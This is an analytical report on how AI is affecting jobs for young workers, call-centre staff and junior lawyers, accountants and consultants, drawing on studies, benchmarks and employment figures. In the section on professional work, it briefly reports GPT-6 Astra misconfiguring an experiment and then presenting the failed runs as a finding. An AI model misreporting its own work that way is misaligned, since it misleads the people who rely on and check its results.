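The size of the gap depends on which companies are sampled. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a sample of 25,000 firms with 4.6 million workers in November 2022. The sample doesn't represent the whole American labour market. The gap is larger in it than in national surveys, and most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration. These are all services, so the 19% figure may be least reliable in a part of the economy that is very important to the refuge claim.

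The government's monthly household survey points in the same direction as the payroll data, but less firmly. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey result compatible in size with the payroll gap, although the definitions and timing differ. Anthropic used the same survey to measure how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. After ChatGPT came out, they entered exposed occupations at a rate that averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a drop that was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such drop.

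Other studies find little or no effect. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke 2026) used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Exposure strongly predicted who used generative AI at work, but using it had no detectable effect on whether workers said their tasks had changed. The interviews took place mostly in the first half of 2024, when only 12% of these workers used generative AI for their jobs. The result is evidence that early effects were small, but weaker evidence that later ones will be.

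A Danish study raises a more serious doubt about the payroll results. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Denmark, but the decline was unrelated to whether a worker's employer encouraged the use of AI. If AI were the cause, the decline would probably be steeper at employers that encouraged its use.

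In the United States, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI compared with those that didn't, while senior employment barely changed. Their study and the Danish one may disagree because they measure adoption differently. An employer can encourage its staff to use a chatbot without automating any of their work, so the Danish comparison could miss companies that stopped hiring beginners because AI agents now answer the simple calls.

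## Customer service and call centres

Whether AI agents can take over simple calls depends on what companies allow them to do and on what happens when they cannot resolve a request. Contact centres handle chats and emails as well as phone calls, and a request can go through several stages before a person sees it. AI can reduce human agents' work or fail at any of these stages.

### How a request reaches a person

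Suppose a customer has returned a pair of boots to exchange them for a larger size, and after ten days the new pair hasn't come. If she opens the shop's app and sees that the parcel is two days away, she probably won't contact anyone. Most AI start-ups in customer service concentrate on preventing contacts like this, according to *Where Will Call Center Workers Go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Prevention fails if the app shows only "return received", which she already knew.

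Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform owned by Alibaba, gets about 400,000 chat requests a day about existing orders. A chatbot answers first, looks up the order history and suggests a solution from a fixed list. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) describes how voice agents in India increasingly handle password resets, order-status queries, appointment confirmations and payment reminders. These tasks are simple enough that the voice agents don't need the most expensive language models.

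According to Ravindran and colleagues, calls that raise several problems at once or mix two languages still need a person. An AI agent can also give a wrong answer confidently, or it may identify the problem correctly but lack permission to fix it. For example, if the warehouse has lost a customer's boots, someone has to approve a second pair.

AI can also help the human agent who then takes over the chat. Armen Kirakosian, a call-centre agent in Athens, told the Associated Press that he no longer writes notes or searches through menus. He often has a customer's full profile in front of him before he says hello, according to the story, which Carrier Management (2025) also published. This help can backfire if the agent trusts a wrong suggestion or if checking a suggestion takes longer than writing a reply.

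The handover to a person can also go wrong. The customer may have to explain everything again, or wait an hour because the company has cut too many human agents. CX Today, a trade publication, says the main risk of such cuts is that companies will make them before their data, procedures and arrangements for passing customers to a person are ready. The research firm Forrester expects junior representatives to increasingly supervise AI agents and step in when one needs a human decision (*AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*).

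Because AI takes the simple requests first, the number of contacts agents handle falls faster than their workload. A centre might get 1,000 contacts a day, 600 simple ones that take 5 minutes each and 400 hard ones that take 15. If AI resolves all the simple ones, agents handle 60% fewer contacts, but their work falls by only a third, from 9,000 minutes to 6,000. Their average contact now takes 15 minutes instead of 9, although no single problem has become harder. This seems to be happening in South Africa's growing outsourcing industry, where Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, reports that AI is taking over agents' routine work and leaving them with harder problems that take longer.

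### Two experiments with AI assistants

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; journal version 2025), the best-known study of AI in customer service, examined human agents who used an AI assistant, not AI that talks to customers. The 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats, labelled with how each chat ended and whether the agent was a top performer.

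The company could train only a few agents at a time, so agents got the assistant on different dates, mostly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how an agent's results changed once the agent had the assistant with how other agents' results changed over the same months. The assistant increased the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from 1.97 to 2.27. Managers decided which agents got it first, which could have distorted the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

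Weaker agents gained most from the AI assistant. The lowest-scoring fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the best fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because they kept some of the improvement when it was down.

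If the number of requests stays the same, a 15% productivity gain lets a company manage with 13% fewer agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, so they couldn't tell whether the company cut staff or hired more beginners instead. The assistant used an early OpenAI model, about two years before ChatGPT came out, and it couldn't do anything without a human agent. The 15% is therefore a poor guide to how an AI agent that issues refunds by itself would affect jobs.

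A more recent experiment at Taobao found much smaller gains in speed. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a random half of them an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the staggered introduction at the software company.

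| | American software company | Taobao |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chat | 43 minutes, about technical problems | 8 minutes, about refunds, returns and deliveries |
| Length of chats | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer ratings | No clear change | 1.2% higher |
| Share of problems solved | No clear change | No clear change |

At Taobao, the assistant reduced the time agents needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9%. But this step took only 36 seconds of an eight-minute chat, so the saving was about three seconds. Agents also used the suggestions in only 29% of their chats on an average day. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would make identification 28% faster and the whole chat 4% shorter.

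Ni and colleagues counted a problem as unsolved if the customer came back about it within three days. This happened after 38% of chats, and the assistant made no measurable difference. They think this is because Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer stayed the same. An agent with the assistant may understand sooner that a customer's boots are lost, and apologise better, but still can't send a second pair if the rules don't allow it. Customers rated the service more highly even though it solved no more of their problems, so a company that looks only at ratings could overestimate what its AI has achieved.

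The AI assistant seems to have made the best agents worse. Customer ratings for agents in the top fifth by earlier ratings fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. These agents apparently spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly. Ratings for the lowest-rated fifth improved by an estimated 0.81 points. Some of this convergence may be chance, since an agent who has a bad month tends to do better the next month anyway. The lowest group's average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98 once they had the assistant, so the estimate implies that AI caused practically the whole rise. I expect some of it would have happened without AI.

 

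Neither experiment suggests that assistants alone would eliminate many jobs. Large cuts are more likely where AI answers customers without a human agent, and the evidence on that comes mainly from employment figures and company announcements.

### Job losses in the United States

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. Official counts listed in *Where Will Call Center Workers Go* had already fallen from a peak of 2.92 million in 2019 to 2.86 million in 2023 and 2.73 million in 2024. The drop between 2023 and 2024 was about 133,000, almost the same as in the following year.

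The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the decline in customer service jobs to slow sharply. Using a slightly different count, it puts employment at 2.67 million in 2025 and projects a loss of 141,800 jobs, or 5%, by 2035. That is about as many jobs as the occupation lost in the year to May 2025 alone. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau expects the whole economy to add 5.9 million jobs over the same decade. The customer service forecast seems optimistic because the losses would have to almost stop soon, while companies are still introducing AI agents.

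The totals don't show how much of the decline AI caused, because companies also moved work abroad and got customers to do more for themselves online. Some employers do attribute their cuts to AI. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that the remaining 5,000 workers share the work with AI agents. These figures amount to a 44% cut, but Salesforce sells AI agents and has a commercial reason to credit them.

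Microsoft, which sells AI customer service tools, reduced its own customer service workforce from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years, counting contractors. Slashdot's *AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun* quotes this figure from a Bloomberg report, along with a Microsoft executive's statement that AI saves the company about $750 million a year in customer service. That is $75,000 for each of the 10,000 jobs, far more than most agents earn, so the savings probably include other things, such as the salaries of people Microsoft would otherwise have hired. In July 2026 Uber cut 10% of its customer service staff, the first time it had directly attributed job cuts to AI (Human Resources Director's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service staff to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026)).

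Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a company that automated customer service too far. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant, after a month in use, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The figure measured workload, not dismissals, and people continued to handle other requests. Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* reports that Klarna saved money but its customers became less satisfied, and that in 2025 it hired back "a handful" of people for problems such as identity theft. The rehiring shows that AI couldn't handle everything, but it was very small compared with the work of 700 agents.

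A survey gives a better idea of what is typical than the dramatic cuts that get the most attention. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026), published in November, reports a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21% said their organisations had cut agents because of AI, and those cuts averaged 16.7% of agents over 18 months. If all the organisations were the same size, this would be a reduction of about 3.5% overall.

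Seven percent of the leaders said they had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to. If the 7% all belong to the 21% that blamed AI for cuts, a third of that group has already reversed some of them. Gartner's analysts warn against cutting staff based on what AI is expected to do, because recruiting and training new agents is expensive.

Hiring freezes may matter more than dismissals. In the same survey, 45% of leaders reported a freeze, while 20% reported forced reductions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. At that rate, a company that hired nobody would lose more than half its agents within a year without dismissing anyone. This fits the payroll records, in which the number of young representatives fell while older groups grew.

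### Call centres in the Philippines and India

Companies have been moving customer service to cheaper countries for decades, so job losses in rich countries don't necessarily mean job losses worldwide. But worldwide employment has started to fall too. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year decline.

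The Philippine outsourcing industry reports growth. Its trade association counted about 1.9 million workers at the end of 2025 and forecasts 1.96 million for the end of 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). In 2024, the advisory firm Avasant estimated that AI could eliminate up to 300,000 of the country's outsourcing jobs within five years (Slashdot, *The World's Call Center Capital Is Gripped by AI Fever*). So far, gains elsewhere in the industry have exceeded any such losses.

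Both sets of figures can be right. The global decline started in high-income countries, and some of their work may have moved to the Philippines. For example, if high-income countries had 60 of every 100 call-centre jobs and lost 8, while poorer countries had the other 40 and gained 2.7, total employment would fall by 5.3% even though it grew by nearly 7% in the poorer countries.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Revelio Labs found that call-centre employment had also stalled or fallen in middle-income countries, while other office employment there kept growing. The Philippine figures cover the whole outsourcing industry, including IT support and back-office work, so some of the reported growth could be in jobs that don't involve answering customers. Revelio Labs and the trade association also collect their data differently, so their totals might not match even if they covered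 the same jobs.

In 2022 the Philippine industry aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, and the lower figure would mean fewer jobs than today. The association's president attributed the change to AI, different demands from clients and more competition from other countries.

India had about 1.6 million call-centre workers, the Philippines 1.8 million and the United States 2.8 million, according to rough counts in *Where Will Call Center Workers Go*. Ravindran and colleagues used prices from industry guides to compare the cost of people and AI in India. A human agent costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including office space and management, while a professionally managed AI voice agent costs 4 to 9. They describe the human as four to five times as expensive, but these ranges suggest a little over twice. Some of the guides come from companies that sell voice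 AI, so the comparison may overstate AI's cost advantage.

AI could also lose its price advantage. Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost today. Ravindran and colleagues explain that the forecast assumes data-centre costs will rise and AI companies will stop using low prices to attract customers. If the forecast is right, Indian and Philippine agents could keep some work simply because they cost less than AI, but only as long as their pay stayed low.

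### When cheaper contacts create enough new work

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has a more hopeful explanation for the Philippine growth. He considers it an example of the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Rogelberg reports that Slok thinks companies will serve more customers in more ways as each contact gets cheaper, and will need more people to do it.

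Whether this saves jobs depends on how strongly the number of contacts responds to their cost. Call this response *d*: when the cost of a contact falls by 1%, the number of contacts rises by about *d* percent. Take an assistant that costs nothing and makes every agent 15% faster. The cost of a contact is divided by 1.15, so the number of contacts is multiplied by 1.15ᵈ. Each agent handles 1.15 times as many, which gives

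jobs compared with before = 1.15ᵈ⁻¹

Employment stays the same if *d* is 1 and grows if *d* is larger.

The condition is stricter when AI replaces agents on some contacts. Let *w* be the share of the agents' work that AI takes over, and *k* its cost as a fraction of what people cost for the same work. The average cost of a contact falls from 1 to 1 − *w* + *kw*, and people do only 1 − *w* of the work on each contact, on average. Then

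jobs compared with before = (1 − w)(1 − w + kw)⁻ᵈ

In the contact centre with 1,000 contacts a day, AI took over a third of the work. The Indian prices suggest that *k* is roughly a half.

| Response of contacts to cost (*d*) | Jobs if AI makes agents 15% faster | Jobs if AI takes over a third of the work at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13% | −33% |
| 0.5 | −7% | −27% |
| 1 | no change | −20% |
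| 2 | +15% | −4% |
| 3 | +32% | +15% |

*d* would have to be about 2.2 to keep every job in the last column. The number of contacts would then grow by half in response to a fall of only a sixth in their average cost. The threshold falls to 1 only if AI costs nothing. The same growth in demand can therefore add jobs where AI assists agents but be too small to prevent job losses where AI replaces agents.

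There is little reason to expect *d* to be as high as 2.2 for complaints and questions. Hardly anyone wants more customer service for its own sake, whereas people did want more of what coal could provide. The number of people who ask about a late parcel depends mostly on how many parcels are late. Some demand is unmet, because some customers give up on hold and some small companies can't afford a phone line. Companies might also make more sales calls if each one were cheaper. But many of these extra contacts would be simple enough for AI to handle too. The calculation assumes that the new contacts are as hard as the old ones, so it probably overstates how many jobs they would save.

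Bad service can also increase the number of contacts. If an AI agent gives a wrong answer and the customer calls twice more, the company handles three contacts for one problem. The extra calls could keep some human agents employed for a while, but the company would have a strong incentive to fix the errors.

The growth in the Philippines is weak evidence for Slok's explanation. Employment there had been rising every year since 2016, well before companies used language models in customer service, and some of the new work may have come from other countries. Slok also points to falling unemployment in the Philippines and India since 2021, but 2021 was a pandemic year, and most people in both countries work outside outsourcing. Worldwide employment is a better test, because moving a job from Phoenix to Manila doesn't change it. If cheaper contacts had created enough new work to make up for automation,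 worldwide employment should not have fallen for two years, unless something else was reducing demand.

The research firm Cavell is more optimistic. It forecasts that the number of human agents worldwide will grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029. But even Cavell expects AI to slow that growth, estimating that there would be another 1.9 million jobs without automation.

### A route into office work

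Call centres have been important to poorer countries beyond the number of jobs they provide. Revelio Labs describes them as a dependable way to get a formal office job in countries where many people work without a contract or legal protection. The jobs taught beginners office skills and paid a regular wage. In the Philippines, outsourcing was the largest source of private-sector employment in 2024, and monthly pay ranges from about $243 to $1,948.

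According to an International Labour Organization paper cited by Revelio Labs, few jobs in lower-income countries are highly exposed to automation, but many of the exposed jobs are entry-level office jobs that have helped women and young people into stable work. A country could therefore lose an important route into office work with little change in its unemployment rate. Rich countries built up large industrial workforces before services took over, but if call centres in Manila stop hiring, young people there may have only informal work to fall back on.

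Better-paid office jobs are still growing in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, but few former call-centre workers get them. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, software, data or customer success (helping business clients get more out of a product), where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These shares leave out anyone who became unemployed and probably miss many who went into informal work.

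American call-centre workers make similar moves. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go* uses a government survey that followed about 9,000 people born between 1980 and 1984. About 8% of them worked in a call centre at some point, but fewer than 2% did so at any one time, and the median stay was under a year. Most held the job briefly before moving on to something else. If AI takes over the calls, many of the people affected will be those who would have been hired next year, and layoff counts won't include them.

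About half of the jobs these Americans took next were in sales or miscellaneous office work. The survey ended in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Language models can now do much of that sales and office work too, so someone who leaves a call centre because of AI may soon face the same competition in the next job.

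## Law, accounting and consulting

Lawyers, accountants and consultants usually earn far more than call-centre agents, but like them, they spend much of their day reading, writing and answering questions. Suppose a client wants to buy a chain of dental clinics and asks a law firm what could go wrong. Junior lawyers read 2,000 contracts, looking for clauses that let a landlord or supplier pull out if the business changes hands. A more experienced lawyer checks their notes and drafts a summary. A partner, one of the firm's owners, reads the summary and advises the client to ask for a lower price.

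If junior lawyers spend 300 hours on a case, an experienced lawyer 60 and a partner 15, the juniors account for 80% of the hours behind the partner's advice. The firm charges the client more for a junior's hour than it pays the junior, and the partners keep much of the difference. Accounting firms and consultancies have a similar staffing pyramid, with juniors who compare a company's records with its invoices or build the spreadsheet behind a recommendation. In return, the juniors learn the trade, and a few become partners.

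A language model can now produce a first version of nearly everything junior staff do in law, accounting and consulting. It can find the relevant clauses in a set of contracts, summarise them, draft a memo and compare the draft with the contracts. People still find out what the client wants, decide which risks are worth raising and take responsibility for the advice. How a firm charges also affects whether it wants AI to do the junior work. If AI reduces 300 hours of work to 30, a firm that bills by the hour loses most of its fee, while a firm that agreed a fixed price keeps the saving.

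### How well AI does professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of such work, uses 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which experienced professionals based on their own past work. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals compared a human's work with an AI's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human in 47.6% of comparisons. These judgments partly reflected taste, since human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

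GDPval gave the AI all the information it needed at the start, but real clients often leave out something important. GDPval has also aged quickly. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it dates from a time when AI agents barely existed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped its version of GDPval from its main index in October 2026.

On newer tests the best scores range from about zero to 100%, depending on how open-ended the tasks are and how strictly the testers mark them. Short, well-defined accounting tasks are close to solved. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, had 12 junior accountants do simplified tasks without AI. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, in less than ten minutes each. Barton works for Mercor, which recruits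 professionals to write tests and training data for AI companies. Also, accountants in an office could have asked a colleague for help. I doubt either point explains such a large gap.

Longer tasks are harder, but AI agents have improved at them very fast. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 tasks collected from investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. In January, the best agent completed 24% of them. By autumn, the best score was 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor revised the test in between, so part of the rise may reflect those changes.

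Scores in law look much worse when the AI gets no credit for partly correct work. On a test by the legal software company Harvey, Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed 18.5% of tasks, according to Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026). Noeri, which sells specialised AI systems, reports 40.5% for its own. Such marking magnifies small weaknesses. If a task has 20 independent requirements and the AI meets each with a probability of 92%, it will meet all of them only 19% of the time. But this is a fair way to mark a contract, because a client who loses money over a missing clause won't care that the other 19 were fine. (On the finance and legal tasks in GDPx nearly every model scores zero, but Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that even the best models usually fail.)

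The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's work, such as designing charts and planning experiments, which resembles a junior consultant's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, but all of their results would still have needed revision. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a finding. The test covered only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that the newest models didn't meet the standard either.

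### The time it takes to check

Someone therefore still has to check the work, and checking can use up the time that AI saves. Suppose a task takes a professional *H* hours. Checking the AI's version takes *R* hours, and the result is good enough with probability *p*. If she does the task herself whenever it isn't, her average time is

R + (1 − p)H

AI saves her time only if *R* is less than *pH*. For a seven-hour task, the average times are:

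| Share of AI's work that is good enough | If checking takes 1 hour | If checking takes 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 6.7 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 48% | 4.6 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 75% | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 95% | 1.4 hours | 3.4 hours |

This is too pessimistic if she can repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, and too optimistic if she misses mistakes, some of which are hard to see. Lau, Dücker and Chaudhary (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, gave AI agents requests that senior bankers normally give to juniors, and found that the agents' files were often inconsistent with each other. If a profit figure in the slides doesn't match the spreadsheet, for example, a reviewer notices only by comparing the two. Models also tend to guess, and in legal research a guess can look exactly like a real precedent. When GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't know the answer to a factual question, it guesses 59% of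 the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Partners have to check juniors' drafts as well as AI's. AI can therefore replace a junior once its drafts take about as long to check as a beginner's, even if they all still need checking.

### Employment so far

Employment figures don't yet show a collapse in these professions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 1.6 million accountants and auditors and expects their number to grow 5% by 2034, and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall 6%. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay on AI and employment, quotes these figures and contrasts them with Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that accountants and auditors had a 94% probability of automation. The number of management analysts, the official category for most consultants, grew 26% between 2019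 and 2024.

The consultants' figure is too old to be much use in judging AI agents, which still failed three-quarters of the APEX tasks in January 2026. Occupation totals also combine first-year auditors with partners, so they can hold steady for years after firms stop recruiting graduates. These professions probably contribute to the shortfall of young workers found in payroll records for occupations exposed to AI, but that shortfall doesn't measure hiring in any one profession.

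### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Even if AI takes over many of a profession's tasks, the effect on pay depends on which ones. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start from the idea that a worker has to be able to do every task that remains in a job. If a machine takes the hardest tasks, more people can do the rest, so employment grows and pay falls. If it takes the easy tasks, the job consists mostly of hard ones, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. (All of this is relative to other occupations.)

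Their main example is a pair of office jobs that computers changed in opposite ways.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks computers took over | Mostly easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly harder ones, such as computing prices |
| Tasks that remained | Resolving problems in the accounts | Counting, stocking and weighing |
| Employment, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−31%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |
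| Typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official lists of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018. They measured a task's expertise by its vocabulary, treating rare, field-specific words as a sign of expert work. Pay and employment moved as they predicted. Separately, they found that occupations which lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

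They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk got more done and companies didn't need that much more bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. The distinction matters for beginners because more training helps if jobs require more expertise, but not if there is too little work.

Language models could make the work of paralegals, who help lawyers with research and paperwork, either more or less expert. The models are good at the harder parts of the job, such as finding relevant cases and drafting court documents, but someone has to check their research. If paralegals do this, they need to know the law well enough to notice when a case doesn't apply, and their job becomes more expert. If lawyers do it, paralegals are left with tasks that many more people could do, such as collecting signatures and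 chasing missing papers, and their job would become more like an inventory clerk's. In both cases there may be fewer paralegals, because the occupation loses so many tasks.

Accountants have so far lost mainly easy tasks, such as matching payments to invoices, and kept the interpretation of tax rules for particular clients. Under Autor and Thompson's argument, losing the easy tasks should have raised accountants' pay and made the profession harder to enter. But language models can also answer many tax questions. If they took over most of the interpretation, the remaining work would require less expertise, and by the same argument, pay would fall and more people could enter the profession. Unlicensed people still couldn't sign audits, so the licence might keep pay high even after the expertise it certifies had lost much of its value.

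### Whether firms can separate the tasks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Silicon Continent replies that companies buy jobs, which are bundles of tasks, and that a machine replaces the worker only if the company can cheaply separate the tasks the machine can do from the rest. Booking a flight was easy to separate from a travel agent's other work, but preparing accounts is harder to separate from advising the client and taking responsibility for the result.

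Several things can keep a job's tasks from being split between AI and a person. A client's simple question may turn out to be part of a complicated problem, and passing work back and forth between AI and a person is inefficient. Doing one task can also make someone better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. And if AI drafts a document that a person signs, it can be hard to tell who is at fault for a mistake.

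I think this argument holds much better for partners than for juniors. Professional firms separated these tasks long before AI. The partner who advised on the dental clinics never read the 2,000 contracts, and she could use an AI's summary as easily as a colleague's. Silicon Continent itself concedes that AI is disrupting junior careers.

AI agents may also weaken some of the ties between tasks. Handovers are a problem only if the AI can't do the next task, and an agent that has read all the contracts can use them when it drafts the memo. Artificial Analysis tests this with projects that would take weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in October 2026, but the scoring ranks models against each other and doesn't show whether a client would accept the work. The contradictory files in BankerToolBench suggest that agents still struggle to connect the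 parts of a long project.

Many professional tasks take place away from the computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the newest models nearly as good as human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but notes that such work is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Lawyers also question witnesses, and consultants have to persuade factory managers who resist change.

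Even a strong bundle may leave work for only a few people. Silicon Continent gives the example of travel agents. Those who remained moved on to planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. But employment is more than 60% below its peak around 2000.

### Licences, liability and trust

In many countries, only a licensed accountant may sign a company's audit, and only a licensed lawyer may represent a client in most courts. These laws can keep AI from replacing a professional even if it does the work perfectly. But they usually don't restrict who drafts the work, so an auditor who needs a team of eight today could sign the same audit with a team of two, as long as she trusts the work enough to sign it.

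An auditor has good reason to be careful because the client, or a bank that relied on the audit, can sue her, whereas nobody can sue an AI agent. Silicon Continent points out that the institutions that hold people accountable, such as company registers, professional licences and courts, took centuries to develop and have no equivalent for AI. But firms already have licences and insurance, and can accept liability for an agent's work as they do for a junior's. Insurers would then strongly influence how much checking a firm has to do.

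Consultants generally need no licence, so they depend more on trust. Clients can't fully judge advice before they buy it, and often still can't for years afterwards. A well-known consultancy has a reputation to lose if its advice is bad. If closing a factory turns out to be a mistake, the board can also share the blame with the consultancy, which it couldn't do with a cheap AI report.

All of these barriers can weaken even if AI does not improve further. Clients may get used to AI advice, and lawmakers can change the rules on who may give it. Lawmakers face a similar choice in medicine over whether AI may prescribe drugs.

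### Whether cheaper advice creates enough work

Cheaper advice could keep people employed if clients bought much more of it. Suppose AI takes over half of a firm's work at a tenth of what people cost, roughly the ratio in Barton's accounting test, and the firm passes the whole saving on to its clients. The average cost of advice then falls by 45%. Keeping every job would require demand to grow by about 1.2% for each 1% fall in price, compared with 2.2% in the call-centre example. This condition is much easier to meet, mainly because AI is so much cheaper than a professional.

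Whether demand responds that strongly probably depends on the service. A company needs one audit a year, whatever it costs. But many people with a visa problem or a bad landlord can't afford a lawyer, so there is a lot of unmet demand for legal help. Cheaper drafting could also create more work, since everyone who receives a lawyer's letter has to answer it.

People who can't afford a lawyer may take their questions to AI instead. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) tests models on 262 questions about American immigration law. In October the best model scored 75%, at about two dollars per question. That is far cheaper than a lawyer, but someone who relies on a wrong answer could lose the right to stay in the country.

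Legal professionals would gain more from this demand if AI referred difficult cases to them, but so far it does this poorly. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the 23 models in one evaluation met only 30 to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services, though they were better at explaining the law. Better referrals would bring new clients mainly to qualified lawyers, while AI could still do most of the research and drafting for each new case.

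### Training without junior posts

Professionals learn by doing the work that AI does most easily. A junior lawyer drafts a contract, gets it back with corrections and does better the next time. Clients have paid for much of this training through the hours that firms bill for juniors. If AI does the drafting, a firm has to pay for the training itself. Because a trained lawyer may leave for a competitor, each firm then has a reason to let others do the training.

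The damage would take years to appear. Say a firm hires 20 graduates a year, and a tenth of them become partners after ten years. If it halves its intake in 2026, it will still have two new partners a year until 2035, and then only one. It could hire partners from other firms, but that would stop working if those firms had all cut their intake too.

AI might also make training faster. The call-centre agents who used an AI assistant kept some of their improvement during outages, and a junior lawyer could practise on a hundred invented cases in the time one real case takes. Checking AI's drafts is a less promising way to learn, because beginners can't yet recognise mistakes. A new researcher, for example, might well have believed GPT-6 Astra's explanation of its failed experiment.

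Firms may also need fewer partners in 2036 if AI can do much of the partners' work by then. A firm that stops training juniors now is counting on this, and if the firm is wrong, it will need about ten years to train new partners.

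## Health care, home care and therapy

A hospital nurse turns patients in bed, watches their breathing, decides whether a change is serious enough to call a doctor, keeps records and calms people who are afraid. A machine would need different abilities for each of these tasks. Home health aides and therapists do the same five kinds of work in very different proportions.

| Kind of work | Hospital nurse | Home health aide | Therapist |
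|---|---|---|---|
| Physical help | Turning a patient, inserting a drip | Washing, dressing and lifting a client | Almost none |
| Watching over someone | Checking breathing and blood pressure | Noticing that a client has stopped eating | Noticing signs that a client may be suicidal |
| Clinical judgement | Deciding when to call a doctor | Very little | Diagnosing a condition and choosing a treatment |
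| Paperwork | Patient records | A log of each visit | Session notes and insurance forms |
| Emotional support | Calming a frightened patient | Keeping a lonely client company | Most of each session |

Software can draft the notes in health care, home care and therapy. Sensors can monitor a sleeping patient, but a person still has to come if the patient falls. A chatbot can talk a therapy client through a bad evening. Machines do less of the physical help than of any other part of this work, and physical help takes up most of an aide's day but almost none of a therapist's.

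### Employment in health and social care

Employment figures show no sign yet that AI is shrinking care work. Between the end of 2023 and September 2025, jobs in health and social care grew three to four times as fast as total payrolls in the United States, Britain and Japan, according to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025).

The American figures for November 2026, which Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) lists by industry, show a similar gap.

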